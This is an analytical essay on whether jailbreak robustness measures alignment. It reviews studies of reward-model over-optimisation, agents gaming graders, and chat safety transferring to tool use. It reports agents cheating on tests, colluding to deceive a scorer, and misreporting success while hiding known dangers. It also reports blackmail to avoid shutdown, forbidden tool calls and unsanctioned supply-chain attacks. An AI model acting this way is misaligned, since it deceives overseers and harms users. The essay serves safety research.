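In a related argument, from an online discussion involving Gao about jailbreaks, the scorer is part of the AI itself. Suppose an AI has learned in training to recognise human wellbeing, and does so accurately in ordinary situations. If it plans by comparing many possible futures, it will favour the ones it rates highest. As in the search through 5,000 answers, the top-rated future may be one that the AI has misjudged. That future might contain no people at all and still be rated above any real improvement in people's lives.

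In goal misgeneralization, a system may encounter situations unlike those it was trained on, but here its own planning leads it to such situations, and it may act to bring them about. Greater ability could make this worse, because a better planner can search through more possible futures.

The argument applies most directly to a system that has an internal measure of value and searches for plans that score well on it. Today's language models have no separate component of this kind, although agents that compare plans may do something similar. Jailbreaks therefore support the argument only by analogy. They show that a learned distinction between good and bad can fail when someone searches for inputs that break it, but they don't show that an AI will search for cases where its own values fail.

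*The Hammer and the Nuke*, an essay on robustness and alignment, considers an AI that can tamper with whatever records its reward. It writes the reward the AI observes as

R̃ = R + ν,

where R is the reward the developers meant to give and ν is whatever tampering adds. An outside attacker would choose ν to hurt the AI's performance, whereas the AI has a reason to make ν as large as possible. Training a system to cope with the worst ν does not teach it to leave a favourable one alone. The essay concludes that adversarial training, a common defence against jailbreaks, would not transfer to this problem. Methods that guarantee the system acts the same way whatever happens to its reward channel would transfer, but nobody has worked out how to specify which parts of the physical world belong to that channel.

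### Correcting the scorer

FAR.AI acknowledges that developers usually keep updating a scorer during training. When the main model starts producing answers that the scorer rates too highly, people can mark them down and the scorer can learn from the correction. A critic of FAR.AI's argument concluded that poor robustness mainly makes training less efficient, because developers need more human ratings. The scorer only has to be right about the answers the current model tends to give.

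Developers can also look for the errors in advance. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained a model to produce poor answers that leading scorers overrated, then used those answers to retrain the scorers. This made the scorers more robust and the training that relied on them more stable.

Correction works only if people recognise a bad answer. If an answer is a long proof or a large program, people may make the same mistake as the scorer. FAR.AI also warned that a model might find new errors faster than people could correct them, especially if developers wanted it to learn something no human can do.

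The disagreement also depends on whether temporary exploitation does lasting harm. Rewarding a model for fooling its scorer might teach it a general habit of deception, which later corrections could hide rather than remove. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, gives some reason to expect this, though the critic saw little. When models learned to exploit the grading of their training tasks, their misalignment scores rose at the same time on every test, including tests for deception and for pretending to be aligned. The released models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no misalignment on the same tests, so reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. The study doesn't settle what happens if developers catch the exploitation early.

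### Limiting the search

In the worked example, a developer could avoid most of the damage by stopping at 100 answers. Actual training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which has a similar effect. In lecture slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes over-optimisation as common and presents such restraints as the way to control it.

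It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training score may still be rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judges. They compared the probability the model gave certain answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The signal peaked within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger models rated the answers highest. But stopping early gives up whatever the model could have learned from further training. A company that wants a system to outperform human experts can't rely only on having it copy them, so it has a reason to keep training.

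### Whether jailbreak defences would carry over

In the discussion involving Gao, a sceptic asked why a method that protects language models against jailbreaks should work on far more advanced systems. The sceptic also doubted that a robust scorer would help if the AI had already learned the wrong goal. The reply was that neural networks have always been easy to fool, so anyone who truly solved the problem would probably have learned something new about them. That seems fair if the solution is general, but not if it is just a better filter.

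### Cheating that no user asked for

AI agents already exploit flawed grading without any attacker. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning. This suggests that such training can encourage the behaviour, though the comparison covers only one family of models. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that some of the agents used weaknesses in a grader to pass off unproven mathematical claims as theorems, and that others found the fraudulent proofs in a shared library. In an August 2026 investigation for the evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that OpenAI agents had worked together to deceive a scorer.

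Such cheating is evidence about alignment that jailbreak tests do not measure. A request to write a program or prove a theorem is harmless, so an agent that cheats on it would never count toward the attack success rate. The evidence also holds regardless of whether an aligned model should follow its developer or its user, because both wanted honest work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Their instructions prohibited getting around the tests and required them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

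Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams, 33% did so in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 broke the rule. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents did.

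When the team's record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw one in the record still cheated. Agents seem to treat the accepted label as permission, but the record also shows them how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which would explain why some also copied rejected cheats.

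The weights of Vaid's agents never changed, so the agents did not acquire the habit of cheating during the experiments. How often they cheated depended heavily on context. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This looks less like a lasting aim than like a rule against cheating that the agents easily break when the context suggests that cheating is acceptable.

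The experiments don't directly test FAR.AI's argument, because the grader was a faulty test instead of a learned scorer and no training took place. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass. But nobody needed to disguise a request or search for a special prompt to get an agent to cheat, and sometimes one sentence about how the grading worked was enough.

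The results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's good record in one setting may not hold in another. Testing agents one at a time can also miss the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna looked fairly honest until it could see its teammates' accepted cheats.

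## What each reading predicts about future systems

Both readings explain why adaptive attacks still work, so the success of those attacks doesn't show which one is right. The readings differ more in what they predict for situations developers did not train for. If safety training has taught a model the intended rules, the model should also follow them in unfamiliar settings, at least when nobody is trying to make it fail. If training has only suppressed known failures, the model should behave well mostly in situations similar to those it was trained on.

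| Question | Separate-problem reading | Shallow-patch reading | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will adaptive attacks keep succeeding? | Yes, until someone solves robustness | Yes, because each patch leaves other gaps | Yes |
| Will more capable models resist attacks better without extra defensive work? | Not much | Not much | Mostly |
| Will gains spread to kinds of harm that developers did not target? | Yes, in the model's own refusals | Very little | No |
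| Will good behaviour in chat carry over to agents? | Yes, when nobody is attacking | Only on tasks that resemble the training | No |
| Will failures without an attacker become rarer? | Yes, fairly generally | Only in situations that developers test | Partly |

The agreement about capability is only partial. People who blame jailbreaks on gullibility might expect more capable models to be harder to fool. But the best precedent for the separate-problem reading is image classifiers, which became much more accurate without becoming robust.

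An observation supports one reading only if it was more probable on that reading than on the other. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and it tells us how far to change the odds:

odds after = odds before × P(observation if shallow patch) / P(observation if separate problem).

Suppose someone gives the shallow-patch and separate-problem readings even odds, and thinks adaptive attacks had a 0.95 probability of still working in 2026 under the first and 0.90 under the second. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would be close together. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so learning that the attacks still work raises the probability of the shallow-patch reading from 50% to only about 51%. An independent observation with a probability of 0.7 under the shallow-patch reading and 0.3 under the other would then raise it to about 71%.

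Another independent observation with the same probabilities would raise the figure to 85%, but a new benchmark that only exposed the same weakness again would leave it at 71%. Ten similar studies of agents may therefore provide little more evidence than one or two.

### Whether capability brings robustness

AISI found a weak positive relationship between models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI was testing an expectation some people held when Davies began working on jailbreaks, that smarter models would understand a situation well enough to refuse harmful requests.

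*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition, in which people attacked 22 models in 44 realistic scenarios for more than $170,000 in prizes. Successful attacks often transferred to other models, regardless of their size or capability.

The R² figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If the comparison included all 22 models, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.13 to 0.65, so capability might make no difference or a substantial one. AISI calculated robustness from a selection of the competition's attacks, so the figure may describe resistance to existing attacks better than resistance to new ones.

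*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents against a simulated user who adapted each request to the agent's last response, in conversations averaging 14.7 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a prohibited action in 2% of cases and Mistral Large 3 in 58%. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, did so in 7%, compared with 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

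Capability looks more important within a single company's models. The rate fell from 47% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to 22% for GPT-4o and between 2% and 8% for the three GPT-5.6 models, but OpenAI also had years to improve its safety training between those releases. The two sizes of Gemma 3 make a better comparison, since Google presumably gave them similar safety training. The larger one failed 29% of the time and the smaller one 38%, which suggests that size helps somewhat.

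Greater capability may help most when the danger is hard to notice. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 computer tasks. Opus did 60 percentage points better on harmful pop-ups but no better on harassment, risky finance or deceptive agreements. In some failures, the agent saw the harmful content but did not treat its next action as one to refuse. Its training seemed to have taught it to refuse to write harmful material, but not to refuse to help use it.

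These results are evidence against the hope that scale alone will make models robust. They do little to show which of the two main readings is right, because neither assumed that scale would be enough.

### Whether the gains measure engineering effort

Davies attributes the gains mainly to targeted investment, and the difference in jailbreak times between kinds of harm supports this. AISI needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for the biological requests its developer had chosen to defend against, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreak times also varied between recent models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

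The thirtyfold difference within one model seems to support the shallow-patch reading, since a model that had learned a general rule against helping with serious harm shouldn't be so much easier to break outside biology. The difference could also come from extra filters that the developer put around the model for biology. AISI notes that some monitors cover only one category of request. If so, the difference might show where the developer added safeguards, and very little about what the model learned.

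This suggests a third possibility, that falling attack success measures engineering effort more than alignment, which would weaken the evidence for both readings. Suppose the unevenness has a probability of 0.9 on either reading if filters caused it, but 0.7 on the shallow-patch reading and 0.3 on the separate-problem reading if the model's own training caused it. Someone who considers the two causes equally likely would average these to get 0.8 and 0.6. The likelihood ratio then falls from 2.3 to 1.3, so someone who started at even odds would move only to about 57% for the shallow-patch reading.

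Tests on models without filters can help separate the causes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computing power an attacker needed to reach a 50% success rate. Safety training by reinforcement learning raised this amount unevenly, with the largest increases for expert advice and disinformation. Uneven protection can therefore come from the training itself. The training seemed to backfire against an automated search for disruptive strings, which never reached 50% on the original Qwen3-4B but did on the safety-trained version. However, this is a small model, and its developers' training may differ considerably from what the leading companies do.

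A company's effort to make its model safer can also be progress on alignment. If its extra training also improves behaviour on harms it didn't target, that is the kind of progress the separate-problem reading describes. Companies could help outsiders distinguish such training from better filters by publishing attack success rates with external filters switched off, for both targeted and untargeted harms.

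The effort explanation also predicts that robustness will fall when a company spends less on it, even if its newer model is more capable. Fable 5.1's weaker result in Franco's tests would fit this prediction, but the attacker had also changed.

### Whether good behaviour in chat carries over to agents

Chat training mostly rewards or penalises what a model writes. An agent also acts, for example by clicking through a website or calling a tool that sends a payment. If the model learned a rule against causing harm, it should apply the rule to these actions too.

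Early agents often carried out harmful requests that the same model would refuse in chat. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that harmful requests to GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat but 74% of the time when the model controlled a web browser, without any jailbreak. In a talk, *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents*, Reddy (2025) gave the example of a request to post false claims about COVID-19 vaccines on a forum. A chat model would call this dangerous and refuse, but the model with a browser did it.

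The problem persisted in newer models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for handling things like patient records and passwords, then asked for data the models were not supposed to retrieve. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls 80% of the time, while the other five models avoided them 21–33% of the time. Sometimes a model refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79.3% of the cases where it refused in writing, compared with 7.2% for Claude.

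Claude's advantage came largely from using tools less. Under the neutral prompt, it called none in 74% of cases. When the models did use tools, each of the six was safe only 11–24% of the time. Claude also often identified the problem correctly and still failed. In one case, it recognized the request as a jailbreak in its reasoning and resolved to follow good security practice. It then decided that the tools had their own access controls and tried to read four secret credentials.

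Most of these scenarios included a jailbreak, so they don't test behaviour without an attacker. The scoring was also strict. In most domains, any call to a tool that returned sensitive data counted as forbidden, so a model that looked at the data and then declined to share it would fail.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text* by giving five open-weight models matching requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests a model refused in chat, 10–52% led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. These percentages leave out how the models handled the requests they had not refused in chat, so they may make the failure of transfer look more serious than it is. Readers can calculate those results from the published totals.

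| Model | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 10% | 14% |

All five models were less likely to act on a request they had refused in chat, so refusals seem to carry over in part. The difference is large for Llama and small for Qwen. Some of the difference may arise because obviously harmful requests are easier to reject in any format.

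Gupta and colleagues also found that the models' internal refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and that a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. A safety reminder in the system prompt reduced Gemma's rate of unsafe calls on refused requests from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

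Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) provide better evidence for transfer in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven small open-weight models a web address and asked them either to summarise the page or to use it for something harmful. The models opened the page for 95–100% of the summaries but only 8–90% of the harmful tasks. The difference was clearer in three closed models, which opened it for 93–99% of the summaries and 21–44% of the harmful tasks. Whether a request is harmful therefore affects what these models do as well as what they write.

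Nawal and colleagues then changed parts of the harmful requests. Replacing the requested action with a neutral one, such as asking for a summary instead of production instructions, changed the rate at which the models opened the page by an average of 19 percentage points. Replacing the dangerous subject with a neutral one changed it by only 8. If the models had merely learned to avoid dangerous-sounding subjects, changing the subject should have had the larger effect. This is modest evidence that they learned something closer to the intended rule.

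The researchers also trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text and checked whether this changed their use of tools. In the three cases where the model kept using tools for harmless tasks, it made fewer harmful calls but still made some. This shows that training a model to refuse in text can also reduce its harmful tool use. But the researchers ran each training recipe only once, and they trained and tested on the same kinds of harmful behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the effect extends to new harms.

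How a developer sets up an agent can matter as much as the model's training. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful agent tasks under a basic setup. When the researchers added an explicit step for reasoning about safety and made refusal an available action, both models refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks and still completed 93% and 99% of the harmless ones. Because such a simple change worked, the models probably already had most of what they needed to judge the requests. But they didn't apply it until prompted, which suggests they hadn't learned a general rule.

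On balance, the agent studies favour the shallow-patch reading, but less strongly than their headline figures suggest. Chat training does affect agents' actions, but not reliably. Most of the detailed evidence also comes from small open-weight models, and the best models in Asif and colleagues' tests rarely failed even under adaptive pressure.

### Whether longer reasoning improves robustness

If jailbreaks work mainly by confusing a model, more time to reason before answering should help. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker could write almost anything. As the model reasoned longer, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero, although the researchers had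 not trained the model against these attacks.

With requests for harmful help, however, the attacker could often find a wording for which an answer did not clearly break the policy, and longer reasoning did not reliably stop this. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law, but it doesn't remove the law's loopholes.

Attacks through images were also harder to stop. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that more reasoning only reduced attack success on a version of o1 with vision from 46% to 39%. They propose that reasoning helps only if a model is already robust enough to follow its instructions when an attacker has altered the input.

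To test this, the researchers used three related image models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each model had to describe a picture that contained a written insult, while an attacker adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat it. They then added an instruction to ignore the writing. For the most robust model, the instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps, a measure of how far the attack is from succeeding, from 12.4 to 21.1. For the moderately robust model the loss barely changed, from 7.0 to 7.2, and the attack on the least robust model succeeded. If the same holds for text, longer reasoning will mostly add to the robustness already trained into a model, and won't replace that training.

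Reasoning can also create a new weakness. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning improved or preserved robustness when the attacker could see only the final answer. When the researchers judged the reasoning itself, robustness fell as the reasoning got longer. A model may work through harmful details before deciding to withhold them, and a user who can read its reasoning can see those details.

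Ri and colleagues found that reasoning made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Forcing models to keep reasoning past the point where they would normally stop did not help either. Turning reasoning on left the usual decision unchanged for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and type of request.

These results are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when the rule is clear and the model has to work out how to apply it. Reasoning would then help less when the policy is vague, or when the model already recognises a request as harmful but complies anyway. This pattern gives some support to both readings. Clear gains on unfamiliar attacks suggest that models can apply a rule beyond their training examples, but the shallow-patch reading would predict the disappointing results on misuse.

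### Whether failures without an attacker become rarer

Failures that nobody tried to cause should be the most informative, because poor adversarial robustness can't explain them as easily. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 600 office tasks in which a harmless request becomes dangerous only when the agent combines facts from different screens. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. According to her record, she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and the session page lists the hot tub at 40 °C.

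General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi took the harmful action in 17.5–91.6% of cases. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the rate fell to 1.1–22.0%. Longer reasoning reduced the rate by 26 to 53 percentage points in the four models that the researchers tested with and without it.

The models often recognised the problem. With reasoning on, the models that Zhou and colleagues questioned about the same pages said to stop in 90–97% of the harmful tasks. But when one version of DeepSeek took the harmful action, it had first written down the conflict in 81–87% of cases. It then usually reported success without mentioning the danger. As with some jailbreaks, the model had the relevant information and didn't act on it.

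But these failures may come from the agent's general difficulty in acting on what it reads on a screen, rather than from safety training. When Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the health limits with spending limits, DeepSeek ignored these even more often. With reasoning on, it broke the spending limits in 92.6% of cases and the matching safety limits in 52.6%, so safety concerns seem to partly overcome the difficulty.

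The leading closed models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action, and GPT-6.1 Sol took it in 3.6% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting. Opus completed 78.4% of the matching harmless tasks and Sol completed 83.6%, while the general-purpose models that took the harmful action more often completed more than 90%. At high reasoning effort, Sol's rate of harm fell to 0.2%, but it finished only 24.2% of the harmless tasks, mostly because it ran out of steps. A low rate of harm can therefore result from caution or inactivity as well as good judgement.

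Other evidence on unprompted failures is mixed. In its 2025 trends report, AISI said it had searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no signs that models had deliberately underperformed. But in September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software or services that other systems rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Agents also still exploit flawed graders without any user asking them to. Some models have clearly improved, but the general decline in such failures that the separate-problem reading predicts has not appeared across all companies and tests.

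### How Leike, Barak and Hubinger weigh robustness

Three researchers at leading AI companies published broad assessments of alignment in late 2025 and early 2026, and they gave robustness very different amounts of attention.

Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was the most optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, written after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Leike relied mainly on automated audits, in which one AI system devises scenarios to make another misbehave and a third judges the result. Audit scores improved markedly between May and November 2025. Anthropic had also used fairly simple training data to reduce "agentic misalignment", such as blackmail to avoid being shut down, to "essentially 0" from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

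The post's main evidence resembles an adaptive attack in that the auditor actively tries to make the model fail, though the post doesn't discuss jailbreaks. Improvement on such a test is better evidence of alignment than improvement on a fixed list of questions. But a defender of the shallow-patch reading could reply that Anthropic trained away a known failure, which that reading predicts developers can do. Leike himself notes that training a model to behave maliciously would be just as easy.

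Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, also considered most current models fairly well aligned. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, he argued that developers had so far faced only the easy versions of the main problems. People could still read and understand what models did, and misaligned models were bad at hiding their misalignment. He worried most about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, which might reward them for gaining resources and for pretending to be aligned.

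Hubinger's post doesn't discuss jailbreaks either. By its reasoning, jailbreaks would seem to be one of the easier problems, since people can usually see the harmful answer and train against it. Yet Hubinger defines inner alignment as making models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. On the shallow-patch reading, jailbreaks show that developers haven't achieved this. People who share Hubinger's main worry could therefore disagree about whether jailbreaks are good evidence for it.

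Of the three, only Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who co-wrote the OpenAI study of longer reasoning, explicitly counted robustness as unfinished alignment work. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak wrote that more capable models were also better aligned by several measures, but that alignment was not improving fast enough for the higher stakes. It lists adversarial robustness, dishonesty and reward hacking among the unsolved problems. Barak was encouraged that models showed little sign of scheming or colluding, which means developers can use them to monitor one another. The monitors would need to be hard to fool, so robustness would matter even when no person is attacking.

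These differences matter less for the long term than they may seem to. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* notes that Leike and Hubinger both expect the hardest problem to come with systems smarter than the people overseeing them. Ryan Greenblatt, whose plan for managing misuse did not require robust models, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" at that stage. Even a perfect record against jailbreaks would leave this problem largely untested.

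All three assessments are also becoming dated, because they came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and before AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra. Leike's "essentially 0" described one kind of failure in Anthropic's models. The later incidents involved a different company's models and different behaviour, so they don't contradict that figure, but they show that success on one known failure had not extended to the whole industry or to every way an agent can go wrong.
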